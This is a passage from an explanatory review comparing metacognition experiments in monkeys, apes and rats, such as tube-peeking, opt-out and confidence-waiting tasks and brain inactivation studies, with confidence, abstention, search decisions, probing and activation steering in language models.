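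The term "first-person" may also be too strong. The researchers didn't test whether another model could predict the same consistency from the question alone, and a question that one model answers inconsistently may have the same effect on others. Training also left the adapted network unable to answer the questions, so it was predicting its accuracy before that training and could not use the prediction to decide whether to answer.

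Teaching a model to abstain, for instance with the rewards in *TruthRL*, raises the same problem. A model that learned to decline questions about obscure people might also decline questions about obscure chemicals. That could be transfer of uncertainty monitoring, or the model may just have learned a slightly broader rule about obscure things.

### What counts as new to a language model

An experimenter usually knows which tasks a laboratory monkey has done before, but language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to find a subject that is new to them. The ophthalmology questions were new to the confidence training, but the models' earlier training text very likely covered ophthalmology, perhaps including which parts students find difficult. Translating the questions into another language would remove familiar wording, but a model could still recognise the subject and its difficulty.

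Models have one advantage over monkeys as subjects for transfer tests. A monkey keeps learning during the test, so only its first few trials are new to it. A model with fixed weights can answer thousands of new questions in separate prompts without learning from them.

An adequate test would have to withhold feedback on the new questions and any sign of which ones the model can answer. Researchers could build such a test with invented facts. They could make up 1,000 people and teach two copies of a model everyone's occupation, then teach one copy the birthplaces of half the people and the other copy the birthplaces of the other half. Every name would be familiar to both copies, and nobody could tell from a question which copy knew the answer.

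If both copies had learned to abstain only on other subjects, each should decline to give the birthplaces it was never taught. That result would be strong evidence against the copies using rules based on topic, wording or fame. It wouldn't rule out response competition, because a copy that never learned someone's birthplace would have no strong answer.

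## Seeking information before answering

In most of the experiments so far, a subject that doesn't know the answer can only avoid the test or bet low. Outside the laboratory, it would often do better to look for the answer. In 2001, Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter introduced the tubes task, the best-known test of whether animals do this.

### Looking into tubes

In the task from the first section, a subject may look into opaque tubes before choosing the one it thinks holds food. On some trials it watches an experimenter hide the food, and on others a screen blocks its view. Marsh (2019) points out that a subject that watched the food go in gains nothing by looking, and that looking takes effort and delays getting the food.

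Call and Carpenter first tested three chimpanzees and three orangutans with two tubes, and later tested more chimpanzees and some two-year-old children with three. Most of the apes and children looked into the tubes more often when they hadn't seen where the reward was hidden.

The task needs little training because apes don't have to be taught to look. An animal learns to use an opt-out paddle only after the experimenter rewards it for pressing the paddle, whereas five of the first six apes looked into a tube on the first trial with the screen. Rewards in the experiment can't explain that first look, but they could explain later ones, since the screen is a public cue and an animal could learn that looking after it appears leads to a reward. Experience before the experiment could explain even the first look, because an adult ape has spent years finding things by looking into holes.

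In 2004, Hampton, Zivin and Murray tested rhesus macaques on a four-tube version of the task. Most of the monkeys looked much more often when they hadn't seen where the food was hidden, according to *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information*. But the monkeys had first received extensive training, some of which encouraged them to look, so this version lost some of the task's main advantage.

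### One trial per monkey

In *Spontaneous metacognition in rhesus monkeys*, Rosati and Santos (2016) tested 120 free-ranging macaques once each, without training them. An experimenter laid two tubes on the ground in a V and appeared to put a fake fruit into the far end of one of them. A monkey could check both tubes at once from the gap at the point of the V.

Scientific American's *Monkeys Can Think about Thinking, Too* reports that 27 of 30 monkeys went to the gap first when a screen had hidden the fruit's placement, compared with 13 of 30 when they had seen it. The other 60 monkeys saw a single tube, whose middle offered no view inside, and fewer than a third of them approached the middle.

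There were no earlier trials for the monkeys to learn from. The single tube also makes it unlikely that uninformed monkeys simply go to the middle of whatever is in front of them. However, the gap in the V had two openings, while the middle of the single tube had none. A monkey that hadn't seen the fruit might go to the spot with the most openings, while one that had seen it would go to the fruit.

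### Varying the effort and the food

In *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) tested the same monkeys repeatedly at a feeding site on Awaji Island. The researchers began training about 30 monkeys, but only ten stayed long enough to finish, so the results come from unusually willing animals.

The researchers used four tubes and varied the experimenter's hand movements instead of hiding the baiting behind an opaque panel. The experimenter put her fingers into only the baited tube on obvious trials and into all four on ambiguous trials. She also raised or lowered the tubes to vary how hard it was to look, and used either a peanut or a food the monkey liked less.

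The monkeys looked on 82% of ambiguous trials and 44% of obvious ones. Eight of the ten looked significantly more often on ambiguous trials, and one looked on nearly every trial of either kind.

| | Looked on obvious trials | Looked on ambiguous trials |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to look, less preferred food | 56% | 92% |
| Hard to look, less preferred food | 29% | 73% |
| Easy to look, peanut | 54% | 92% |
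| Hard to look, peanut | 37% | 69% |

The monkeys therefore looked needlessly on 44% of the trials where they knew the answer, and failed to look on 18% of those where they didn't. The experimenter adjusted the height for each monkey so that it would look on only some trials. This partly determined both rates, so the difference between them is more informative than either rate alone.

Suppose a monkey chooses the right tube with probability p if it doesn't look and q if it does. If the food is worth V and looking costs c in effort and time, looking is worthwhile when

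(q − p)V > c.

On ambiguous trials, the monkeys found the food 25% of the time without looking and 82% of the time when they looked, so looking was worth 0.57V, where V is the value of the food. On obvious trials, they found it 99% of the time without looking and 100% of the time when they looked, so looking was worth 0.01V. Unless looking took almost no time or effort, they should hardly ever have looked on obvious trials.

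The monkeys remembered where the food was, because their first look on these trials went to the right tube 95% of the time. Call has compared such looks to a traveller's checking again for a passport that is almost certainly in the bag. The monkeys may also have looked because they liked seeing food.

### Rival explanations

**Searching until food appears.** An animal might explore whenever it can't see any food and stop when it finds some, without registering what it knows. After finding the other tubes empty, such an animal would always look into the last one before choosing it. Apes chose the last tube without looking on 17% to 34% of trials, depending on the species, but the Japanese macaques almost never did.

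Better evidence comes from tasks in which the animal can't simply be searching until it sees food. The review by Subias and colleagues describes chimpanzees trained to use symbols that had to name an item in an opaque box, and checked the box first if they didn't know what was in it. In an experiment by O'Madagain and colleagues, chimpanzees saw two rewards through windows in two boxes and chose the larger. The experimenter then turned the boxes to show the rewards through lenses that changed their apparent size. When this second view conflicted with their choice, the chimpanzees peeked in from the top before choosing again. Five-year-old children did the same, but three-year-olds didn't. The chimpanzees could see food throughout, so its absence can't have prompted the search.

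Monkeys can also adjust how much they search. *Rats adaptively seek information* describes macaques that had to classify a picture covered by several patches. Each button press removed one patch, and the monkeys pressed more often when the patches hid more of the picture.

**Learned cues.** If an animal has only learned to look after a certain hand movement or a screen, making it harder to look should either change nothing or reduce looking about equally whether or not the animal needs to look. When looking took more effort, great apes cut their needless looks but kept most of the useful ones, which is good evidence against a fixed habit.

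The evidence from the Japanese macaques is weaker. Subias and colleagues emphasise five monkeys that looked less on obvious trials when looking was hard, but still looked often on ambiguous ones. The drop was statistically significant in three of them. But two other monkeys, Gattsu and Puriko09, reduced their looking more on ambiguous trials than on obvious ones. For the group as a whole, making it harder to look reduced the odds of looking about threefold on obvious trials and about fourfold on ambiguous ones, which is roughly what we would expect from a learned habit. The experimenter's hand movements and the time she took also differed between the two kinds of trial, and seven of the monkeys had seen some ambiguous trials in an earlier study.

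**Response competition.** Hampton compares an animal in this situation to a rat in a maze that knows where the food is, runs straight to it, and so has little opportunity to explore. Likewise, a monkey that saw the food go into a tube may reach for that tube before it looks. A more attractive food should strengthen the urge to reach and so reduce looking on trials where the food's location is obvious.

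*Do apes know that they could be wrong* (Call, 2010) tested this with 26 great apes and found that they checked more often when the food was better. That contradicts the prediction, although the apes may have enjoyed seeing the better food more. The macaques as a group looked about equally often for both foods. Four tended to look more for peanuts on obvious trials when looking was hard, but none of these increases was significant. These results don't support response competition, but with about 20 trials per monkey in each condition, they can't rule out a moderate effect.

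Hampton's memory test limited response competition by separating the responses, but the usual tubes task lets the animal look and choose at the same time. However, Basile and colleagues found no support for response competition in monkeys that could ask to see an answer again.

**Curiosity.** The philosopher Peter Carruthers and the psychologist David Williams propose that a monkey that sees food disappear becomes curious, and that the content of its curiosity is something like "where is the food?" Curiosity drives it to look, as fear drives it to run. In their account, the monkey responds to its ignorance without representing itself as ignorant. Subias and colleagues think this account explains their results better than learned cues or response competition do.

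It is hard to find experimental evidence against curiosity as an explanation, because curiosity can respond to effort, food quality and missing information in the same way as metacognition. *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* proposes checking whether an animal's search suits the specific information it lacks. An animal that needs to know whether a tool works should inspect the tool, not the place where the food is. Such a targeted search would rule out general restlessness in uncertain situations, but an animal curious about the tool would inspect it too.

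Subias and colleagues suggest measuring each monkey's self-control in other tasks. If the monkeys with the least self-control look most on obvious trials, their needless looks probably come from impulse rather than a wish to confirm what they remember. The useful looks would still need an explanation.

### Rats that look behind them

Earlier attempts to show information seeking in rats had failed. Roberts and colleagues put a barrier in front of a sign that told rats which arm of a maze held the food. As the barrier got higher, the rats made more mistakes, and there was no evidence that they looked at the sign before choosing. They could still be right half the time by guessing, so looking may not have been worth the climb. Foote and Crystal let rats hear a noise again, but the rats didn't choose to do so significantly more often on hard trials.

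In the 2023 study, rats could get the information by turning their heads. Six rats started each trial by poking their noses into a lit hole on the right. If they poked it again after eight seconds, a dim light came on for two seconds in the left-hand hole, behind them, and poking that hole earned water. The right-hand light stayed on, so a rat had to look back to find out whether the left-hand hole was lit. In a control task, the right-hand light went out and the left-hand one came on brightly, so the rats didn't need to look back.

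The rats looked back about three times as often when they needed to, and did so faster. They also looked back less as they gained experience, which could mean they were learning the timing and no longer needed to check. But they also came to look back less in the control task, where no information was missing, and the two declines weren't reliably different. The rats may just have been dropping a movement that usually went unrewarded.

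The researchers acknowledge that the rats could also have turned round because their anticipation of the water grew as the eight seconds passed. They think associative learning alone can't easily explain the difference between the tasks. However, looking back in the main task sometimes revealed a light the rat would otherwise have missed, and so led to water. In the control task, the rat never needed to look back to get water. Reward alone could therefore have maintained the habit in the main task and weakened it in the control task.

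### When a language model should search

A language model with a search tool can write a query instead of an answer. Software runs the query and adds the results to the model's input, and the model continues writing. A model can also call other tools, such as a calculator, or ask the user a clarifying question.

The tubes task suggests a way to judge these decisions. Researchers can give a model each question twice, once without the search tool to see whether it answers correctly, and once with the tool to see whether it searches. A search is unnecessary if the model was right without the tool. If the model has the tool but doesn't search and answers incorrectly, it has missed a search it needed.

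The abstention experiment by Kumaran and colleagues allows a rough version of this comparison if abstaining is treated as a stand-in for searching. By the estimates given earlier, GPT-4o abstained on 53% of the questions it could answer, which would correspond to needless searches, and answered 37% of those it couldn't, which would correspond to omitted searches.

GPT-4o declined 63% of the questions it would have got wrong and 53% of those it would have got right, a gap of ten percentage points. The macaques' rate of looking differed by 38 points between ambiguous and obvious trials. But the macaques had an easier task, because the experimenter either showed them where the food was or gave them almost no idea. GPT-4o partly knew many of its answers and got some right by luck, and a search is still useful when the answer would have been a lucky guess.

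Cacioli's tests offered hints, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered without one. Its score implies that it did so on more than four fifths of the questions it would have got wrong without a hint. Since taking a hint halved the credit, many of these decisions may have been sensible.

As with the monkeys, the right number of searches depends on the penalty for searching. Suppose a model is 95% likely to be right after a search. If there is no penalty, it should search whenever it is less than 95% sure of its answer, and a high rate of needless searches is weak evidence about its self-knowledge. If each search deducts a fifth of the credit for a right answer, the model should search only when its chance of being right without searching is below 75%. A model that monitors its knowledge should respond to such a penalty by giving up the searches it needs least, as the great apes did.

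### Searching by kind of question

A model could do well on both rates without monitoring its own uncertainty. Suppose it knows the answers to 10 of 100 questions about this week's news and 90 of 100 about ancient history. If it searches for every news question and no history question, it searches needlessly for 10 of the 100 questions it can answer and fails to search for 10 of the 100 it can't. Both rates are 10%, better than the macaques' 44% and 18%, but the model has only learned to search when a question is about news, as a monkey might learn to look whenever there is a screen.

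As with abstention, the control is to compare questions of the same kind. This model never searches on the history questions, whether or not it knows the answer. A model that monitors its own knowledge would search mainly for the ten it doesn't know. Ackerman's Delegate Game suggests that surface features of the questions may also influence decisions to search. When models in that game could pass questions to a teammate, these features often influenced the decision as much as the models' own uncertainty did.

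The test with invented birthplaces from the previous section would be stronger, with a search tool in place of the option to abstain. Each copy of the model should look up the birthplaces that only the other copy has learned.

Clarifying questions are harder to interpret. If a user asks a model to book a table for Friday but doesn't name a city, anyone reading the request can see that the city is missing. Asking "which city?" shows that the model noticed a gap in the request, not in its own knowledge. A more informative test would have the user name the city early in a long conversation and ask for the booking later. The conversation would then contain the city, so the model should ask for it only when it can no longer retrieve the name.

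## Confidence in the brains of monkeys and rats

An animal that opts out, bets low or takes another look may be monitoring itself, but a simpler explanation often fits the same behaviour. Neuroscientists have tried to tell these explanations apart by recording from brain cells while animals make these decisions. They have also disabled parts of the brain to see whether confidence judgements can be impaired while perception and memory still work.

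### A sure reward that arrives late

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, had two rhesus monkeys watch a cloud of dots. Some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, and the rest moved at random. The monkey had to judge the direction, and the researchers made this harder by moving fewer dots together or by showing the dots for less time. After a delay of more than a second, the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. It got a drink for a right answer and a brief timeout for a wrong one.

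On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared during the delay. Looking at it earned a guaranteed drink about 80% as large as the one for a correct choice. By then the dots had been gone for at least half a second, so the monkey had to judge their direction on every trial without knowing whether it could opt out.

If we ignore timeouts, a monkey should take the guaranteed drink whenever its chance of being right is below 80%, so it had good reason to opt out when it could only guess.

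The monkeys opted out more often when the motion was weak or brief. They were also more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones at almost every strength and duration, and the same pattern appeared on trials that replayed exactly the same dots. This difference in accuracy, which Natua's experimenters couldn't show, means that the monkeys weren't relying only on what was on the screen. Only two monkeys took part, but they did more than 150,000 trials.

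The researchers recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the parietal cortex that helps plan eye movements. Each neuron becomes active before the eyes move to a particular part of the screen, so the researchers put one of the two direction targets there. While the monkey watched the dots, the neuron's firing rose if the monkey later chose that target, fell if it chose the opposite one, and stayed in between if it opted out. This difference was present before the third target appeared.

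The intermediate average firing before opt-outs does not seem to come from mixing trials with high firing and trials with low firing, because the firing varied significantly less from trial to trial than such a mixture would. Among trials with the same motion, the monkey was also more likely to opt out when a neuron's firing happened to be close to the middle.

For another 19 neurons, the researchers put the third target at the location each neuron responded to. Until that target appeared, the neurons' firing didn't depend on whether the monkey later opted out. This counts against the idea that the monkeys treated weak motion as a third category with its own response, since a plan to look at the third target should have affected the firing before the target appeared.

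However, the recordings are also consistent with response competition. A monkey with intermediate neural activity has no strong tendency to look at either direction target, so it may choose the third target, when that appears, only because neither competing tendency is strong.

### One running total

Kiani and Shadlen explain both decisions with a single quantity, a running total of the evidence for one direction over the other. The total starts at zero and drifts up or down as the monkey watches. The monkey settles on a direction when the total reaches a fixed upper or lower limit, or when the dots disappear. The sign of the total determines which direction the monkey chooses, and its size and the time taken determine how likely the choice is to be right.

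Time matters because the monkey doesn't know how strong the motion is. Suppose it is weak on half the trials and strong on the rest. In each time step, the total moves in the correct direction by an average of 0.2 when the motion is weak and 1 when it is strong, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the total is 2 after one step, the motion is probably strong, and the chance that the total points the right way is 89%. If it takes eight steps to reach 2, the motion is probably weak, and the chance is only 71%. If opting out earns a guaranteed drink worth 80% of the full one, the monkey should answer in the first case and opt out in the second.

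The researchers fitted the model's three adjustable values to the monkeys' accuracy on forced tests and to how often they opted out. Without further adjustment, the model closely predicted their accuracy on chosen tests (R² = 0.95).

This success supports a sceptical reading of the experiment, which Kiani and Shadlen largely accept. They write that the mechanism removes the need for metacognitive explanations, since a monkey could learn from its rewards alone to opt out when the total is small or slow to build up. They add that the monkey might still be aware of how certain it is, and that this awareness might draw on the same neurons. The model is close to the one that Jozefowiez and colleagues proposed for behaviour, but it uses the running total where theirs uses how a stimulus seems to the animal.

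A computer simulation makes the sceptical reading more plausible. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes an artificial neural network that learned a similar opt-out task by reinforcement. The network came to represent its decision and its confidence in a single variable, much as the parietal neurons seem to.

The simplest version of the model is probably incomplete. If a monkey can answer as soon as it is ready, the total should always be at the same limit when it answers, so only the time taken can guide its confidence. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, recorded from groups of parietal neurons in monkeys doing this version of the task. Shortly before the monkey answered, the activity of neurons linked to one of the targets carried information about whether the choice was right. The brain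 area that helps to form the decision therefore contains more information about accuracy than the model's single total, although this doesn't show that the monkey uses that information.

### Right and wrong answers

Researchers who find a neuron that fires more for easy stimuli can't conclude that it represents confidence, because it might just respond to the stimulus. *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence* (Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues, 2008) addressed this problem by comparing neurons' firing with what models of confidence predicted. The researchers trained rats to sort odours into two categories and varied how close each odour was to the boundary between them. They recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps to predict rewards.

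The prediction comes from signal detection theory. An odour leaves a noisy impression on one side of the boundary, and the rat gives the answer for that side. Its confidence depends on how far the impression is from the boundary. The table shows the average distance for right and for wrong answers, measured in standard deviations of the noise.

| Strength of the stimulus | Accuracy | Distance when right | Distance when wrong |
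|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

Confidence rises with the strength of the stimulus on right answers and falls with it on wrong ones. A strong stimulus leads to an error only if noise carries the impression across the boundary. The impression then usually ends up just on the wrong side, where confidence is low.

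A rat that had learned only which odours are hard would be equally confident in its right and wrong answers to the same odour, and more confident in both when the odour was easy. The table shows a different pattern, so a neuron whose activity follows that pattern can't be responding to the odour alone.

Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, describe the 2008 recordings as evidence that the rat orbitofrontal cortex explicitly represents confidence. Some neurons in this region fire more as confidence rises, according to *Adaptive neurons compute confidence in a decision network*.

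The pattern is good evidence against explanations based on learned public cues in the stimulus, but not against associative models in general. In a model like that of Jozefowiez and colleagues, expected reward would follow the same pattern, because it is also highest for impressions far from the boundary.

Masset, Ott and colleagues set a higher standard in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, arguing that a confidence signal can support metacognition only if it arises regardless of where the evidence came from and guides more than one kind of behaviour. As their title indicates, they think orbitofrontal neurons meet both conditions. Their test is the neural counterpart of the transfer experiments, though a signal of expected reward might also generalise.

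### Rats that wait for water

To connect such signals with behaviour, Lak and colleagues used waiting time as a bet that rats would place without much training. Ten rats sniffed a mixture of two odours and went to a port on the left or right to indicate which odour was stronger. If the rat was right, water arrived after half a second to 8 seconds. If it was wrong, nothing happened, and the rat eventually left to start a new trial. The researchers also withheld the water on 10% to 15% of right answers to see how long the rat would wait.

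Water usually came early, so the longer a rat waited in vain, the more likely it was that it had made a mistake. It should leave when the chance of water arriving in the next moment falls below what it could earn by starting again. If C is the rat's initial confidence, τ is the time constant of the delays (1.5 seconds here) and k is the number of rewards it earns per second on average, the best waiting time is

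τ ln[C/(1 − C) × (1 − kτ)/(kτ)].

For a rat that earns one reward every ten seconds, this comes to 2.6 seconds at 50% confidence, 3.9 seconds at 70% and 5.9 seconds at 90%.

The rats' waiting times fitted the model well. Their accuracy rose from about chance on the shortest waits to nearly perfect on the longest. With stronger mixtures, they waited longer when they were right and less time when they were wrong, matching the predictions in the table.

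Response competition can't explain this, because the rats had already answered. They probably weren't using slow answers as a cue either, since they sniffed for about the same time whatever the mixture. Waiting time gives a finer measure of confidence than a choice between two bets. But it also depends on how long a rat expects the water to take, and many of the rats waited a little longer if they had got the previous trial right.

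### Switching off parts of the brain

If confidence depends on a brain region that the primary response doesn't need, disabling that region should disrupt confidence but not accuracy. Five lines of research have reported such results.

| Region | Animals | Primary response | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulvinar | Monkeys | Unimpaired | Opted out more often |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 4 rats | Unchanged | Waiting times separated right from wrong answers less well |
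| Three areas of the frontal cortex | Monkeys | Unaffected | Judgements about memory became less accurate |
| Superior dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 3 monkeys | Unimpaired | Fast responses were a poorer sign of right answers |
| Area 46d of the prefrontal cortex | 2 monkeys | Unchanged | Waiting times no longer separated right from wrong answers |

The pulvinar is a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the visual cortex. *Cerebral hierarchies* summarises a 2013 study by Komura and colleagues, who found that about 30% of pulvinar neurons fired more when monkeys behaved as if they were certain. When stimuli were equally clear, monkeys were more likely to opt out if these neurons fired less. When the researchers silenced the neurons with muscimol, a drug that temporarily suppresses neural activity, the monkeys opted out more often but categorised the stimuli as well as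 before.

**Orbitofrontal cortex.** Lak and colleagues used the same drug in their waiting experiment. The rats sorted odours as accurately as on control days and waited just as long on average. But they waited less than usual after right answers and more than usual after wrong ones, so their waiting time was a less reliable sign of whether they were right.

The researchers implanted tubes for the drug in nine rats, but in five of them some tubes missed the intended area. These five rats were a useful control. In three, the drug went in too far to the side and changed neither accuracy nor waiting. In the other two, some of the drug reached the piriform cortex, which processes smells, and their accuracy dropped.

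In studies published in 2017 and 2018, Miyamoto and colleagues had monkeys take memory tests and then bet on their answers. They temporarily silenced three small areas of the monkeys' frontal cortex. Subias and colleagues report that this made the monkeys worse at judging their memories but not at the memory tests themselves.

*Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Kwok, Cai and Buckley, 2019) reports that the effect depended on what the monkey had to remember. One area mattered for things the monkey had seen longer ago, and another, further back, for things it had seen recently. A third, at the very front of the brain, mattered for recognising that something was new. A general change in the monkeys' willingness to gamble doesn't easily explain such specific effects, because it should have affected all their bets.

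**Superior dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.** Kwok and colleagues compared three monkeys with permanent damage to this region, near the top of the frontal lobe, with three that had orbitofrontal damage and seven that had no operation. The monkeys saw a cross on a screen and later had to choose which of two crosses was in the same position. All three groups remembered the position about equally well. In the more spatially demanding version of the task, only the monkeys with dorsolateral damage had lower metacognitive sensitivity.

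However, these monkeys never reported their confidence. The researchers treated fast responses as confident and slow ones as unsure, and measured how well speed correlated with accuracy. The task had no second response, so it doesn't meet Hampton's third criterion. A monkey can respond faster when it remembers without monitoring its memory. The damage evidently changed how the monkeys reached their decisions, but this is weak evidence that it affected their monitoring.

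The orbitofrontal group's intact sensitivity seems to conflict with the results from rats. But the two experiments differed in species, task and measure, and a moderate effect would be easy to miss with three monkeys in the group.

**Area 46d.** In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance*, Cai, Jin and colleagues (2022) gave two monkeys a bet like the rats'. After judging which of two pictures had the higher resolution, a monkey had to keep its hand on the screen for an unknown time to earn any reward. The researchers applied a single magnetic pulse to area 46d 100 milliseconds after either the pictures appeared or the monkey answered, and compared both timings with a sham treatment.

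Neither pulse affected accuracy, response time or the average wait, whereas the magnetic stimulation described earlier had damaged a monkey's memory. Only the early pulse affected confidence. Both monkeys waited longer when they were right than when they were wrong after the sham treatment, but not after the early pulse. The early pulse also removed the expected pattern in which clearer pictures lead to longer waits on right answers and shorter waits on errors.

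The later pulse clicked and tapped the scalp in the same way, so distraction alone probably doesn't explain the effect. The timing also suggests that the pulse disrupted confidence as it was forming, before the monkey had to act on it. But the monkeys waited for several seconds after answering, and a single brief pulse may have missed the moment when they decided to give up.

Cai and colleagues also checked whether the monkeys based their waits on how quickly they answered. Normally the two were uncorrelated, but after the early pulse, the monkeys waited less when they had answered slowly (r = −0.195). The researchers suggest that the monkeys fell back on response time, a public cue, once they could no longer consult a private state. However, response time accounted for only about 4% of the variation in waiting, and the difference from the sham treatment was modest (p = 0.025).

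### What a dissociation rules out

A dissociation occurs when an intervention impairs one ability and spares another. These dissociations show that confidence can't depend on exactly the same processes as the primary response, since damage to shared processes would have harmed both. They also make it unlikely that the animals became less sure because they saw, smelled or remembered less well.

A dissociation can still have several causes. In this made-up example, an animal is right on 75% of trials, and an intervention changes its bets but not its accuracy.

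| | High bets after right answers | High bets after wrong answers | High bets overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Less willing to gamble | 50% | 15% | 41% |
| Bets no longer follow the evidence | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the second row, the animal separates its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as before, but it needs more certainty before it bets high. In the third row, it can no longer separate them at all.

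The pulvinar result could belong in the second row. Lak and colleagues point out that silencing the pulvinar might have made the monkeys less willing to take risks, or less attentive, and that either would increase opt-outs. *Dorsal pulvinar inactivation leads to spatial selection bias without perceptual deficit* reports that two macaques tended to avoid targets on one side when the dorsal pulvinar on the opposite side was silenced, although they could still discriminate colours about as well as before. A bias like this might also change how often a monkey opts out, depending on where it has to look to do so.

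The waiting experiments are better evidence, because the average wait stayed the same while the relation between waiting time and accuracy weakened or vanished. An animal that had only become impatient or averse to risk would have waited less after every kind of answer.

Even so, the third row could mean either that the animal lost its estimate of whether it was right or that the estimate was intact but no longer influenced the bet. This distinction matters for the orbitofrontal cortex because damage there also makes animals worse at adjusting when rewards change. In Kwok and colleagues' study, the monkeys with orbitofrontal damage had trouble updating the value of a rule in a card-sorting task.

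Lak and colleagues argue that a loss of reward expectations can't account for their results by itself, since the rats waited longer after wrong answers. This rules out a general drop in expected reward, but not a loss of expectations tied to a particular choice, which is all confidence is in their model. An experiment could separate confidence from other reward expectations by adding a light that signals on some trials that water is very likely. If rats with a silenced orbitofrontal cortex still waited longer when the light was on, but didn't wait longer after correct answers, the loss would be specific to confidence.

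Subias and colleagues connect these experiments with the psychologist Josef Perner's distinction between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. A monkey with a disrupted prefrontal cortex still remembers or sees what it needs to, since it answers correctly, but it bets as if it didn't. They take this as support for a basic, non-verbal form of metacognition.

The results partly meet Crystal and Foote's demand for a second representation, because the disrupted process is separate from the one that produces the answer. But one process can be separate from another without representing it. If the prefrontal cortex merely receives a copy of the evidence and turns it into a bet, cutting off the copy would have the same effect.

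### Changing the evidence

Other experiments have changed choice and confidence together. Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, trained two monkeys on the moving-dots task with the late sure reward. On half the trials, they passed a weak electric current into areas of the visual cortex that respond to motion. Neighbouring neurons there tend to respond to the same direction, so the current could activate a group that favoured, say, rightward motion.

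The monkeys then chose that direction more often. In the researchers' model, the current had about the same effect as making another 11% of the dots move that way. If the current favored rightward motion and 3% of the dots were moving left, the display would have looked to the monkey as if about 8% were moving right.

The monkeys' confidence shifted along with their choices. With the current on, they opted out less often when the dots moved in the neurons' favoured direction and more often when the dots moved the other way. Across 63 stimulation sites, the shift in choices and the shift in opt-outs were closely correlated (r = 0.87). The monkeys didn't opt out more often overall, as they might have if the current had simply confused them.

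The researchers also tried a current about ten times as strong at eight sites, which activated neurons with many different preferences. The monkeys became less accurate and opted out on 49% of trials instead of 45%. So they could express more doubt when the current degraded the evidence, but the weak current mostly seems to have changed what the evidence favoured. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* reports the reverse experiment. Suppressing such neurons with light also biased both choice and confidence, but only temporarily.

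These results are consistent with the dissociations. Lak and colleagues think the brain probably computes choice and confidence together, in regions that handle perceptual decisions, and then passes confidence on to the orbitofrontal cortex. If so, interfering with the evidence before confidence is passed on should change both, while interfering afterwards should change only confidence.

Researchers could test this by electrically stimulating a monkey's visual cortex while silencing a frontal area that confidence depends on. The current should still shift the monkey's choices but should no longer shift its bets.

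## Confidence signals inside language models

Neuroscientists can record from only a small fraction of an animal's neurons, and a drug that silences a brain region disrupts everything that region does. In an open language model, researchers can read and change any activation (a number the model computes as it processes text). They can look for a confidence signal before the model answers, alter it, and see whether this changes how often the model declines to answer.

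### Reading activations with a probe

Google's Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers. At each token, every layer receives a long list of numbers, adds to their values and passes the list on. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final token into a score for each possible next token.

A researcher trains a probe in four steps:

1. Give the model many questions and save its activations at one token and one layer.
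2. For each question, record the quantity to predict, such as the model's confidence.
3. Find a weight for each number in the list so that the weighted sum comes close to that quantity.
4. Test the weights on questions not used in step 3.

Real lists of activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose one had only two, 2 and 1. With weights of 0.1 and 0.3 and a constant of 0.2, the predicted confidence would be (0.1 × 2) + (0.3 × 1) + 0.2 = 0.7.

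As with the probes that Ashuach and colleagues trained, success doesn't show that the model uses the information. A probe could probably detect from the same activations whether a question mentions a year, even if mentioning a year didn't affect whether the model abstained. The researcher found the probe's weights, and the model's later layers need not combine the activations in the same way.

Kumaran and colleagues, whose earlier experiment gave models a fifth option to abstain, trained probes on Gemma's activations during the forced test. They took the activations at the colon after "Answer", where the model has processed the question and the four options but hasn't yet chosen one. At layer 37, the probes explained 58% of the variance in answer-probability confidence and 39% in verbal confidence.

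The 58% is less surprising than it sounds, because the model computes its answer probabilities from the activations at this token, so the information has to be there by the last layer. The result for verbal confidence is more interesting because the model gave those ratings later, in response to a separate prompt. The activations also explained 27 percentage points more of the variance in verbal confidence than answer-probability confidence did alone.

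As a control, the researchers trained probes at the end of the question, before the options, and these explained almost nothing, so the signal doesn't come only from the question's topic. It could still reflect public cues in the options, such as how many are obviously silly. Training a probe on another model's activations for the same questions, as Ashuach and colleagues did, would help check this.

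The activations were a much poorer guide to whether Gemma was right. The best probe for correctness had an AUROC of 0.59, about the same as the 0.62 for answer-probability confidence. The probe also didn't help predict abstention once the two confidence measures were accounted for. There was no sign that the activations contained accurate information about Gemma's errors that it didn't report, although a more complex probe might find some.

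### A signal nobody has identified

After the researchers accounted for both confidence measures, the signal remaining in Gemma's activations still predicted which questions the model would later decline, with an AUROC of 0.77. Accounting for the full set of probabilities on the four options reduced this only to 0.75. Kumaran and colleagues leave open what the signal is.

Response competition could make a model abstain more often on one question than on another, even when its confidence is the same on both. When the model must choose one of four answers, the probabilities depend only on the differences between the answers' scores. Suppose the scores are 4, 0, 0 and 0 on one question and 2, −2, −2 and −2 on another. The model's confidence is 95% both times. If the option to abstain is then added and always gets a score of 2, the probability of abstaining is 11% on the first question and 49%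 on the second. The overall level of the scores can't be recovered from the four original probabilities, but a probe could read it from the activations.

### Steering abstention

To find out whether a signal affects behaviour, researchers have to change it. In activation steering, they take two groups of questions that differ in the quantity being studied, average the model's activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. They then add a multiple of this difference to the model's activations on new questions. If the averages were (3, 1) for confident answers and (1, 2) for unsure ones, the steering direction would be (2, −1). Adding half of it to an activation of (1, 2) would give (2, 1.5).

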